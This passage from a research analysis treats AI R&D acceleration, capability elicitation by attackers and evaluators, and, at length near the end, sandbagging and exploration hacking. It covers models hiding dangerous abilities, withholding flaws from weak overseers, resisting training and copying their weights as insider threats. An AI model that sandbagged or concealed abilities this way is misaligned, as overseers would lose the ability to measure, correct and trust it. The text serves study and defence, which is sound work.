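METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of v for one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

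METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure of this improvement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
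| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

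Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so an unredacted report might not settle the matter either.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers:

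1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effect of labour goes as its square root, so a two- to threefold speed-up in methods takes four to nine times the labour.
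3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the present labour gain at about tenfold, which is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

Small differences at the start of this calculation become large ones by the end. Suppose training compute and better methods each contributed half of past progress. For overall progress to be v times as fast, methods have to improve 2v − 1 times as fast, which takes (2v − 1)² times the labour. Doubling the pace of progress therefore takes nine times the labour. METR would not be surprised by a speedup of either 1.3 or 3, and these take about 2.6 and 25 times the labour, even before the third step.

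Other estimates of researchers' gains are mostly lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. In April 2026, before the assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as useful as if they worked four times faster at everything. These figures cover different people and dates, so they can't refute Cotra's tenfold estimate, but they are a reason not to treat it as a measurement.

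In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's result but finds it unsurprising, and asks why so many people expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic.

Critics object to both the secrecy and the measures. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling its pace, but wrote in a private version of the same report that a doubling was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calls the redactions irresponsible and argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. At 80% reliability, benchmark trends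 imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured for the same models on its internal work.

Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark results don't carry over directly to everyday research. It doesn't show that AI has no effect on the pace of research, since a tool that fails at long projects can still save time on short ones. METR's assessment is similarly limited because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and an index can rise quickly while models remain poor at judgement.

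We don't yet know how much faster alignment research has become, and this affects how much of it can be done within the band. Suppose Cotra is right that labour has become ten times more productive, and that experiments matter as much as labour in alignment research too. Alignment work would then go √10 ≈ 3.2 times faster. If capability progress doubled in speed, a band that used to take a year to cross would take six months and allow 1.6 years' worth of alignment work. But if only half of alignment work sped up this much and the rest didn't speed up at all, the overall speed-up would be 1.5, and the six months would allow only about nine months' worth, less than the year's worth that would have been done before the danger threshold without any speed-up.

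### Measurements that would settle the question

No published study measures how much elicitation improves both alignment research and dangerous skills in the same models. McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget but had no alignment research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI each studied research at essentially one budget, without a matching test of a dangerous skill. A good result in hacking and a poor one in research are therefore little evidence of how much elicitation added to either.

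A better experiment would run several models, trained with different amounts of compute, on both kinds of task, with the same token budgets and equal effort on scaffolds and fine-tuning. Each kind should include some tasks that a program can score and some that it can't. Otherwise, the result might only show that checkable tasks gain more than uncheckable ones.

One could then convert the results into compute-equivalent gains. Suppose a larger budget raises a model at x = 26 from 30% to 50% on dangerous tasks, and a model at x = 27 reaches 50% without it. Then g_D = 1. If the same budget raises the model at x = 26 from 20% to 25% on alignment tasks, and a model at x = 26.3 reaches 25% without it, then g_R = 0.3, and the band is 0.7 powers of ten narrower. Repeating the measurement near each edge of the band would show whether the gains change with model size.

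Grading would be the main expense, because experts needed days to review each paper that Kirgis and colleagues gave them, and five models working on 20 projects at three budgets would produce 300 papers. Chan and colleagues suggest easier ways for companies to compare the automation of safety and capabilities research, including staff surveys and AI research evaluations. Randomized trials that compare people with AI would take much more effort. Surveys could show whether a company's safety researchers gain less from AI than its other researchers do, but they would not separate the effect of elicitation from that of stronger models.

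## Whose elicitation effort should set the danger threshold

Comparing research gains and hacking gains fairly requires equal elicitation effort on both. Setting the danger threshold requires a different standard, because it depends on the strongest elicitation by anyone who can get access to the model. A company's evaluators may have six weeks with the model, while a military laboratory with a stolen copy may have years.

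Let g_a be the gain in dangerous capability that actor a can achieve, in powers of ten of training compute, and let g_test be the gain that the developer's evaluators achieved. Then:

g_D = the largest g_a among the actors with access

elicitation gap = g_D − g_test

A positive gap means the evaluators underestimated the danger. If nobody with access can match the evaluators, the gap is negative and the evaluators overestimated the danger.

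The formula simplifies by treating a capability as equally dangerous whoever has it. A government with its own weapons laboratories can get far more out of a model than an amateur, but may learn little that its scientists could not have worked out. An amateur who elicits half as much may acquire an ability they never had. Each actor therefore has its own danger threshold as well as its own gain, and the most skilled actor does not always set the upper edge.

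### Who might do the eliciting

The table compares the candidates roughly.

| Actor | Access | Skill | Compute | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's evaluators | weights, helpful-only version, training code | high in AI, patchy in weapons fields | whatever the company allots | weeks or months, shared among many risks | the company's own records |
| Realistic misuser | a guarded service, or an older open model | low to moderate | modest | months on one goal | mostly public |
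| State with stolen weights | weights, perhaps not the training code | high in both | large | years | may include secret weapons data |
| Researchers working on open weights | weights | the best ideas of thousands of people | large in total, small per project | no limit | public data and many private sets |
| The model | its own work inside a company or for customers | its own | what it is given or can take | as long as it runs | whatever it meets in use |

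The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines non-state outside attackers as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The definition concerns break-ins at AI companies, but it is also a usable estimate of the resources of a capable criminal group that might misuse a model.

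Money hardly limits such a group. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators used ten runs per model, and a million dollars would buy nearly 12,000 at that price. The group is more likely to lack skill or access to a model that will comply with its requests.

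The research community's size helps it elicit more from a model. If different groups' success at elicitation follows a bell curve, the best of ten groups would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Real researchers do better than this because they read one another's papers and start from the best published method. They can also apply training methods invented after the weights were released.

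Unlike the others, the model doesn't need to break in. The EU Code already lists AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and this includes a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

In a Redwood Research post on capability elicitation, Josh Clymer separates two purposes that evaluators often mix. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve by modifying or using the model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do in situations the tests did not cover. Both use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but different evidence justifies each.

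The developer tests with stand-ins for the people and models it distrusts. A red team plays the human attackers, and the developer replaces the real model with one built to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could. Clymer calls these stand-ins *bounding adversaries*. If a stand-in is at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces, its score is an upper limit on the real danger.

Suppose a company wants to know how many backdoors, or hidden ways in, its coding model could slip into customers' programs. The red team would first prompt the model to attack in a set of practice tasks while the company's usual monitoring runs. The evaluators would then consider whether the model might do better in real use, for instance because it held back in the tests, and test a more pessimistic version. Finally, they would extrapolate to the number of backdoors over a whole deployment.

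Judging a human-bounding test mostly requires comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and are probably more skilled. Both groups read the same published research, so both can use a better scaffold when somebody posts one.

The model is harder to bound, partly because people may not think of the best way for an AI to do a task. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A developer who trains a model to copy human demonstrations could therefore get worse performance than the model would achieve with its own strategy.

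No red team that a developer could hire can stand in for the whole research community, because it would be smaller and would have to use methods that do not exist yet. Clymer suggests that developers forecast improvements in these methods and watch for them. A developer can treat a deployment as a series of short periods in which the available methods stay fixed, and test again as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the software stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer must still be able to respond to a bad result.

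Developers can check whether a bounding adversary does at least as well as a smaller crowd. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching or beating their combined efforts with an internal method. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

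The comparison tested ways to bypass a filter rather than the capability the filter restricts, and Anthropic judged its own result. It is still the right kind of evidence because Anthropic compared its stand-in with the people the stand-in was meant to represent. A similar check for dangerous capabilities would give outside teams several months to elicit them from the same model, then see whether any team beat the developer's score.

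### Why the developer may be ahead or behind

The developer has a large advantage over an outsider who can only use the model through a service with safeguards. Its evaluators can use a version that never refuses, adjust the weights and ask the people who trained the model what it does best. The outsider has to get past the safeguards first, and the company can close the account at any time. An evaluation that uses the developer's advantages will therefore probably overestimate what an ordinary customer can do with the model.

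But evaluators work to a release date and have many dangers to cover. Suppose a team of eight has six weeks to test for eight kinds of risk, which gives each risk six person-weeks. Ten attackers who spend half a year on one goal put in 260 person-weeks, more than 40 times as much. The real difference is smaller, since a better general scaffold helps the evaluators with every risk at once. Attackers still have the advantage of knowing their target, while evaluators have to guess which of many possible attacks to practise.

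How much this extra time helps depends on the task. Palisade Research scored well above earlier testers on one hacking benchmark by improving its agent. But in its first open contest, an entry that took 17 hours did as well as one that took about 500 hours. Extra months matter most when early attempts fail for reasons that more work can fix.

Attackers also have a stronger incentive than a company's evaluators to find dangerous capabilities, because an attacker wants to use them, whereas the company may have to delay a product. Even honest evaluators may stop once the score looks settled, particularly if the budget has run out.

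A competent developer's elicitation probably sets a safe upper bound on what people can get from the model through its service. There is much less reason to think this bound holds for a determined group that has the weights.

### What outsiders gain without the weights

Someone can benefit from a frontier model without stealing it or getting past its safeguards. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained weaker open models on a guarded frontier model's harmless answers and then tested them on eight chemical-weapons tasks. Their measure compares the improvement with the original distance between the two models:

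gap recovered = (trained open model − original open model) / (frontier model − original open model)

If the original open model scores 2, the frontier model scores 7 without its safeguards, and the trained open model scores 4, training has recovered 40% of the 5-point gap. In the main experiment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open models never refused even before training, so the improvement came from better answers rather than greater willingness to answer.

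The effect grew with the amount of training data and the strength of the frontier model. A company that improves its closed model may therefore also increase what people can elicit from open models, even if its own safeguards work as intended. The safeguards did limit the effect somewhat, since training on openly harmful answers produced a larger one.

A score on written instructions does not show that anyone could carry them out. Kaunismaa and colleagues used another AI as the judge, which agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared but lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. Both models in the main experiment date from 2024, and the share recovered could be quite different with current models.

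If the two models differed tenfold in training compute, and scores rose evenly with the logarithm of compute between them, the 39% would be worth about 2.5 times the compute. Nobody has shown that either condition holds, so the 39% should not be read as a compute-equivalent gain. The result still shows that testing each model separately is inadequate, because an outsider can combine a closed model's knowledge with an open model's lack of restrictions.

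### How long a closed model stays ahead

Open models themselves are also improving. AISI tested two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The shorter lag comes from tests on 70 small tasks, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI found the same matches with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, so the small token budget does not explain the result. On the 32-step network attack The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out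 seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

These estimates probably overstate the lag slightly, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models. They also predate any open model released to compete with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that made an unusually large jump in April 2026. Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI / CAISI reported that it scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six and seven times. Barry later estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models on an index compiled by Epoch AI.

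If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, an open model that lags closed ones by four to seven months is about 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude behind. Better elicitation can outweigh that gap. Suppose misusers get a 3× gain (0.5 orders of magnitude) from a guarded closed model, while the research community gets a 20× gain (1.3 orders of magnitude) from an open one. The difference of 0.8 exceeds the lag, so the open model would be more dangerous despite starting out weaker.

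The comparison also overstates what the public can get from closed models. The closed models had their safeguards disabled in the British and American tests, but the versions on sale have them enabled. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's tests of the open models. The best open model may therefore already be more useful to someone who wants help with a crime than a closed model that is half a year ahead.

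The lag gives people who defend computer systems some time to prepare before an equally capable model appears without safeguards. Until then, the closed model's developer still controls that level of capability.

### What current rules ask developers to match

The EU Code comes closest to a direct answer. It defines elicitation as work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the relevant appendix as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the way people will use the model. Developers must also minimize deception by the model during tests, so the Code covers both of Clymer's purposes. Suitable methods include fine-tuning and changing the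 inference compute, scaffold and tools.

In the European Commission's text, "model" normally includes versions with few or no safeguards, which rules out relying on a model's refusals. The Code is one way to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The two standards in the appendix can require different levels of elicitation. State-of-the-art methods may achieve much more than a small criminal group could, but less than a government could or than methods that appear next year. The sensible reading is that the developer has to meet the higher standard.

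Anthropic's rule on elicitation effort used to be more explicit. Its first policy, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", reasoning that specific methods go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February and last changed in July, has no clause specifically on elicitation. The company promises only "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk.

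The adversaries now appear in the danger thresholds instead. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and for new ones it considers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Once AI can automate research and development, the safety argument should cover state-backed users, malicious employees up to the chief executive, and AI systems that manipulate the evidence. Anthropic recommends these arguments for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them on its own. It has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

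OpenAI's thresholds likewise specify the adversary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it designs elicitation to detect capability levels that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. For biological and chemical weapons, the High level concerns help for "novice" actors, and one route to the Critical level is help for an expert with a new kind of threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also describes a group of less developed risks for which the company is still working on elicitation techniques. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that sandbagging is one of them, so when OpenAI wrote the framework, its methods for cases where the model is the adversary were less mature than its methods for human misuse.

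AI Lab Watch also quotes OpenAI's statement that it regards "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. OpenAI thus admits that other people may get more from the model later, so a test result below the threshold cannot by itself show that the model will stay below it. OpenAI (2026) has since published a document that relates its practices to European and Californian law, but says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

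Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". In version 3.0 of its framework, the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help given to "low to medium resourced actors".

| Framework | Standard for elicitation | Main actors |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | state of the art, and at least the level of likely misusers | misusers and the model |
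| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "significant effort" on the case for risk | from people with a science degree to state-backed teams, insiders and AI systems |
| OpenAI, version 2 | good enough to detect the danger thresholds | novices at High and experts at Critical, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | avoid underestimating the model's full capabilities | people with low to medium resources, for the first weapons threshold |

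METR found a commitment broadly like this in seven of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none. METR counted Anthropic among the seven based on a policy the company has since rewritten.

A rule that names the adversary is more useful than one that requires "significant effort", because an outside reviewer can compare the red team with that adversary. If the adversary is ten professionals, the reviewer can ask whether the red team was larger and more skilled, or had as much time as they would. But naming a novice can set the bar too low if a skilled person publishes a scaffold that any novice can download.

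### How the answer changes with deployment

Suppose a model would reach the danger threshold at x = 27 without elicitation, and the developer's evaluators achieve a 10× gain. They would put the upper edge at 26.0. With other invented gains, the true edge depends on who gets access:

| Who has access | Gain | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a guarded service | 5× | 26.3 |
| A state that steals the weights | 20× | 25.7 |
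| Everyone, for years after an open release | 50× | 25.3 |

A model at 25.5 would be below the danger threshold if offered as a service but above it if released openly. A model at 25.9 would pass the developer's test and be safe to sell, but it would become dangerous if a state stole it.

**Internal use.** While a company keeps a model to itself, the people to worry about are its own staff and thieves. The model itself is a greater concern here than in any other setting, because it may work on the company's code, its security and the training of its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause harm through outside use than through use inside the company. The argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than the company believes.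 A red team of human attackers does little to test that claim, so most of the evidence has to come from generalization-bounding elicitation.

To set the danger threshold, a developer has to judge how likely theft is. A developer who assumed that a powerful state would certainly steal every model would have to use that state's elicitation for all of them, and might find no band left between useful and dangerous. Ignoring theft would be a worse mistake for a model that only good security keeps out of reach. It is reasonable to count the elicitation of any actor whom the developer's security could not keep out for the whole time the model stays dangerous. Better security then raises the danger threshold without any change to the model.

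**API access.** When customers use a model through an API, the developer's elicitation effort should match that of the most skilled misusers among them. The developer should test a helpful-only model, since someone may get past the safeguards, and include fine-tuning if customers can do it. It can test again as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary. But it cannot withdraw the answers people have already collected, so evaluators also need to know how much those answers could improve an open model.

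Once a model's weights are public, the danger threshold depends on what the whole research community can elicit, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. OpenAI tried to anticipate this with worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but it could use only the methods of 2025. Later tests can still warn the public, but they cannot restore the developer's control. The threshold for an open release therefore has to allow for elicitation that nobody has tried yet, whereas for a closed model that allowance need only last until the next test.

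## When the model itself decides how much ability shows

Repeated tests can detect the gains from better scaffolds and training methods, but only if the model does its best on them. A model that recognizes a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might give wrong answers about viruses so that its developer releases it with fewer safeguards, or it might do mediocre work on a method for catching dishonest models.

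*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) separates sandbagging on tests of dangerous ability from sandbagging on work that safety depends on. A model that hides a dangerous ability changes only the developer's estimate of the band's upper edge. A model that withholds research effort raises the lower edge itself, because that edge depends on the work the developer gets.

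This affects the band in the same way as poor elicitation by the developer. In the earlier example, the developer got a 2× gain where 10× was available, which left a band only 0.3 powers of ten wide. The developer would still think the band was a full power of ten wide, because its estimate of the danger threshold is too high by the same amount that the lower edge has risen. Stronger models are probably better at sandbagging, which would make the error larger at the upper edge than at the lower one.

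Josh Clymer describes a dilemma for sandbagging models in the Redwood Research post that distinguished bounding people from bounding the model. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, for example by putting an unusual number of bugs into important safety research, its poor results look suspicious. But if it underperforms at research in general, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit, because every engineer working to improve the model is trying to raise that performance. The dilemma is easier for the model to escape when nobody knows how well it should perform.

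### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

Clymer's argument for fine-tuning as a remedy has three steps, which he applies to extracting safety work as well as to measuring danger:

1. If the model would underperform in the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance.
3. Where the signal punishes underperformance, training removes it.

One argument for the third step is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and a few examples are enough to train refusals away.

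The first step can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If secret cooperation between AIs falls in the test half, and the model hides only that ability, training never covers it. Developers may also keep the two halves different on purpose, since training on the dangerous task itself could teach the skill. A model may also be able to tell its own writing from a person's, so it could imitate human demonstrations faithfully in training and still hold back when it writes an answer alone. Clymer suggests mixing human passages irregularly into the model's own text so that it can't predict which passages are human.

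The second step depends on people recognizing or demonstrating good work. It helps that a person can spend a week checking what an AI produced in five minutes. But a model may be better than people at a task, or its best approach may be one no person would think of. The developer would then reward work below the model's best, and might teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes.

This step is the most likely to fail in alignment research. Suppose a model offers its second-best idea for an experiment and withholds its best. If graders prefer the better idea 77% of the time, as Baig and colleagues estimated for human researchers, their ratings are noisy but still favor the better idea, and enough examples would average out the noise. If the graders can't see why the better idea is better, they will rate the two equally however many examples they read, and training will give the model no reason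 to offer its best.

Even with a good signal, the third step can fail. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. If a model sandbags very rarely, it loses so little reward that training may not remove the behaviour, which matters if a single success would be catastrophic. Clymer also considers abilities that training did not directly produce. For example, a model that practised learning over days might become able to learn a new subject over a month, and its developer might have no way to train it to display the longer skill.

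A developer who can't rely on fine-tuning may instead try to show that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer lists three kinds of evidence for this: the model can't devise sandbagging strategies, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it fails on hard problems rather than easy ones. When he wrote the post, he thought models could not yet sandbag selectively. The audits of ordinary models from 2026 make it much harder to claim that a model can't devise sandbagging strategies.

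### Models built to hide ability

To find out which methods recover hidden ability, researchers need models they know are hiding some. They make these *model organisms* by training or instructing a model to underperform. Experiments on them show what kinds of sandbagging elicitation can undo, but not how often a model would sandbag without being trained or instructed to.

Fine-tuning usually unlocked the password-locked models of 2024, which was encouraging. But the limits that Greenblatt and colleagues found match the weak points in Clymer's argument. Training on subjects outside those they had locked did little to unlock the model. Reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. Training on a weaker model's demonstrations also fell short, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation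 of Claude 3, for which the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used password-locked models and added a harder kind of model organism, the *circuit-broken* model, whose training scrambles its internal activity whenever it would otherwise use the hidden ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that only fine-tuning worked on code.

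Evaluators also need to know whether a model is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can be detected. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

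| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Main methods | reading transcripts, prompting, probes | fine-tuning |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Its *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flagged the sandbagger it missed, but the team did not trust them, partly because the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

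Fine-tuning removed sandbagging much better than the blue team's score suggests. The team trained each model on a stronger model's correct answer to one question from the relevant test. This brought out the full performance of the model that sandbagged broadly. The other model, which the red team called Oak, sandbagged only on a hacking test, and the blue team ran out of time before it could train on tasks that need tools. Training Oak on other kinds of question did not raise its hacking score. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one hacking demonstration raised that score by about 35 points. Clymer's first step clearly failed in Oak's case.

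Fine-tuning raised Oak's hacking score by more than the 13 points its password unlocked, so it had also brought out ability that the model was not hiding. Fine-tuning improved honest models too, one of which gained 10 points on science questions, so improvement after training is weak evidence of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to place the upper edge doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging, because only its ability after training matters. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test tasks themselves for now. However, their sandbaggers were also password-locked, which may have made them unusually easy to unlock, and their tests all had clear right answers.

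### Changing a model's internals

Work from 2026 recovers hidden ability by editing a model's activity while it runs, leaving the weights alone. At each stage of processing, a language model represents its text as a long list of numbers. Le and colleagues compare these lists when a model is answering honestly and when it is holding back, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction v of length one. If h is the model's current activity and t is the typical honest position along v, the edit is:

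new h = h − (h · v)v + t v

The first subtraction removes the model's current position along v, and the last term replaces it with the honest position. In one small model, the position was −28 when the model held back and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance. This threshold may explain why *The Elicitation Game* found that steering a model's activity did not work, since a push in the right direction has little effect if it is too small.

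On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about weapons. The method worked much less reliably on code and failed on circuit-broken models.

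The method's main weakness as a safety test is that it needs examples of the model not holding back. Le and colleagues could produce these with the password, or by removing the cue or instruction that made the model underperform. An evaluator facing a model that sandbags on every biology question would have no such examples in biology. Examples from another subject might work, given how well the direction carried over, but only if the model holds back in the same way on both subjects. Le and colleagues needed different directions for models they had prompted to underperform and models they had trained to do so.

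*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, which move information between words. When a model sandbags, heads that normally act together become less coordinated. Switching off the heads that changed most, or adjusting them with a little training, recovered part of the hidden ability. On the two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, adjusting the heads with training reached about 52% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 18–39%, but simple prompting with examples or with the start of an answer reached 50–58%.

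Fine-tuning did surprisingly poorly given the earlier results. The demonstrations came from a general-knowledge test, whereas the models had been hiding knowledge related to weapons, so this may be the same problem as with Oak. No method is best on every model, so evaluators who want an upper bound should try several and keep the highest score.

### Withholding what the overseer cannot find

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. Finke and colleagues instead built a model that withholds what its overseer would probably miss, a setup closer to the problem in alignment research. The task was to find security flaws in code. The overseer, a weaker model, found about 8% of the hard flaws, while the stronger model originally found 71%.

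After training, the stronger model still reported at least 92% of the easy flaws but none of the hard ones, even after ten rounds of questioning by the overseer. Light further training raised the share of hard flaws it reported to only 3–8%, but eight times as much training on unrelated conversations raised it to 40%. Training on the weaker model's own attempts at the hard problems also overcame the stronger model's resistance to reporting hard flaws, with only slightly more training than the light amount.

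An overseer who checked only the easy flaws would have rated this model excellent. The model still named the hard flaws in its private reasoning about as often as before, but the overseer was not allowed to read that reasoning. Developers can often read such reasoning, though Finke and colleagues expect future models not to need to write it down.

Weak overseers may still be able to recover the performance a model hides. Finke and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryd and colleagues (2026), who trained sandbagging models first on a weak model's annotated answers and then by reinforcement learning with the weak model as judge. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance. But unlike the models Finke and colleagues built, those models were not built to resist elicitation.

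### Why reinforcement learning depends on exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on the actions it takes, so a model could avoid certain successful actions to prevent training from strengthening them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*.

A common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the group has mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the training weight for that attempt is:

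Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the model shifts towards what worked. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so every weight is zero and the rewards don't change the model. From the outside, a model that avoids succeeding looks much like one that can't succeed.

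In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could keep underperforming through further training. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, to underperform on biosecurity questions or on coding tasks relevant to AI research, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning.

Instructions alone did not produce lasting resistance to training. A model told to underperform at writing fast code for AI chips recovered within 100 training steps, while a model trained to do so was still underperforming after more than 500. Other models held back only when they detected signs of a safety test. One of them passed about 65% of test cases in ordinary programming tasks but about 20% when it detected such signs, and the lower figure barely changed during training. Another became less accurate on biosecurity questions in test-like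 conditions, even though the training rewarded accuracy, and continued to learn normally elsewhere. Some less thoroughly trained versions stopped holding back.

Supervised fine-tuning on benign examples quickly reversed the resistance. The biosecurity model's accuracy in test-like conditions rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps. The coding model recovered in about 100 steps of training on demonstrations from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after Jang and colleagues had filtered out the poor ones. A developer may therefore not need expert demonstrations if there is a way to pick out a weak model's best answers. Tests can do this in programming, but nothing equivalent is available for research that people can't grade.

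Sandbagging could also be detected. A separate AI that saw only the models' final answers could distinguish the sandbaggers from weaker models that were doing their best. Small random changes to the weights sometimes raised the sandbaggers' scores, whereas they lowered the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. Training was harder to resist on tasks that give partial credit, because some attempts usually scored a little better than others and training could reinforce those.

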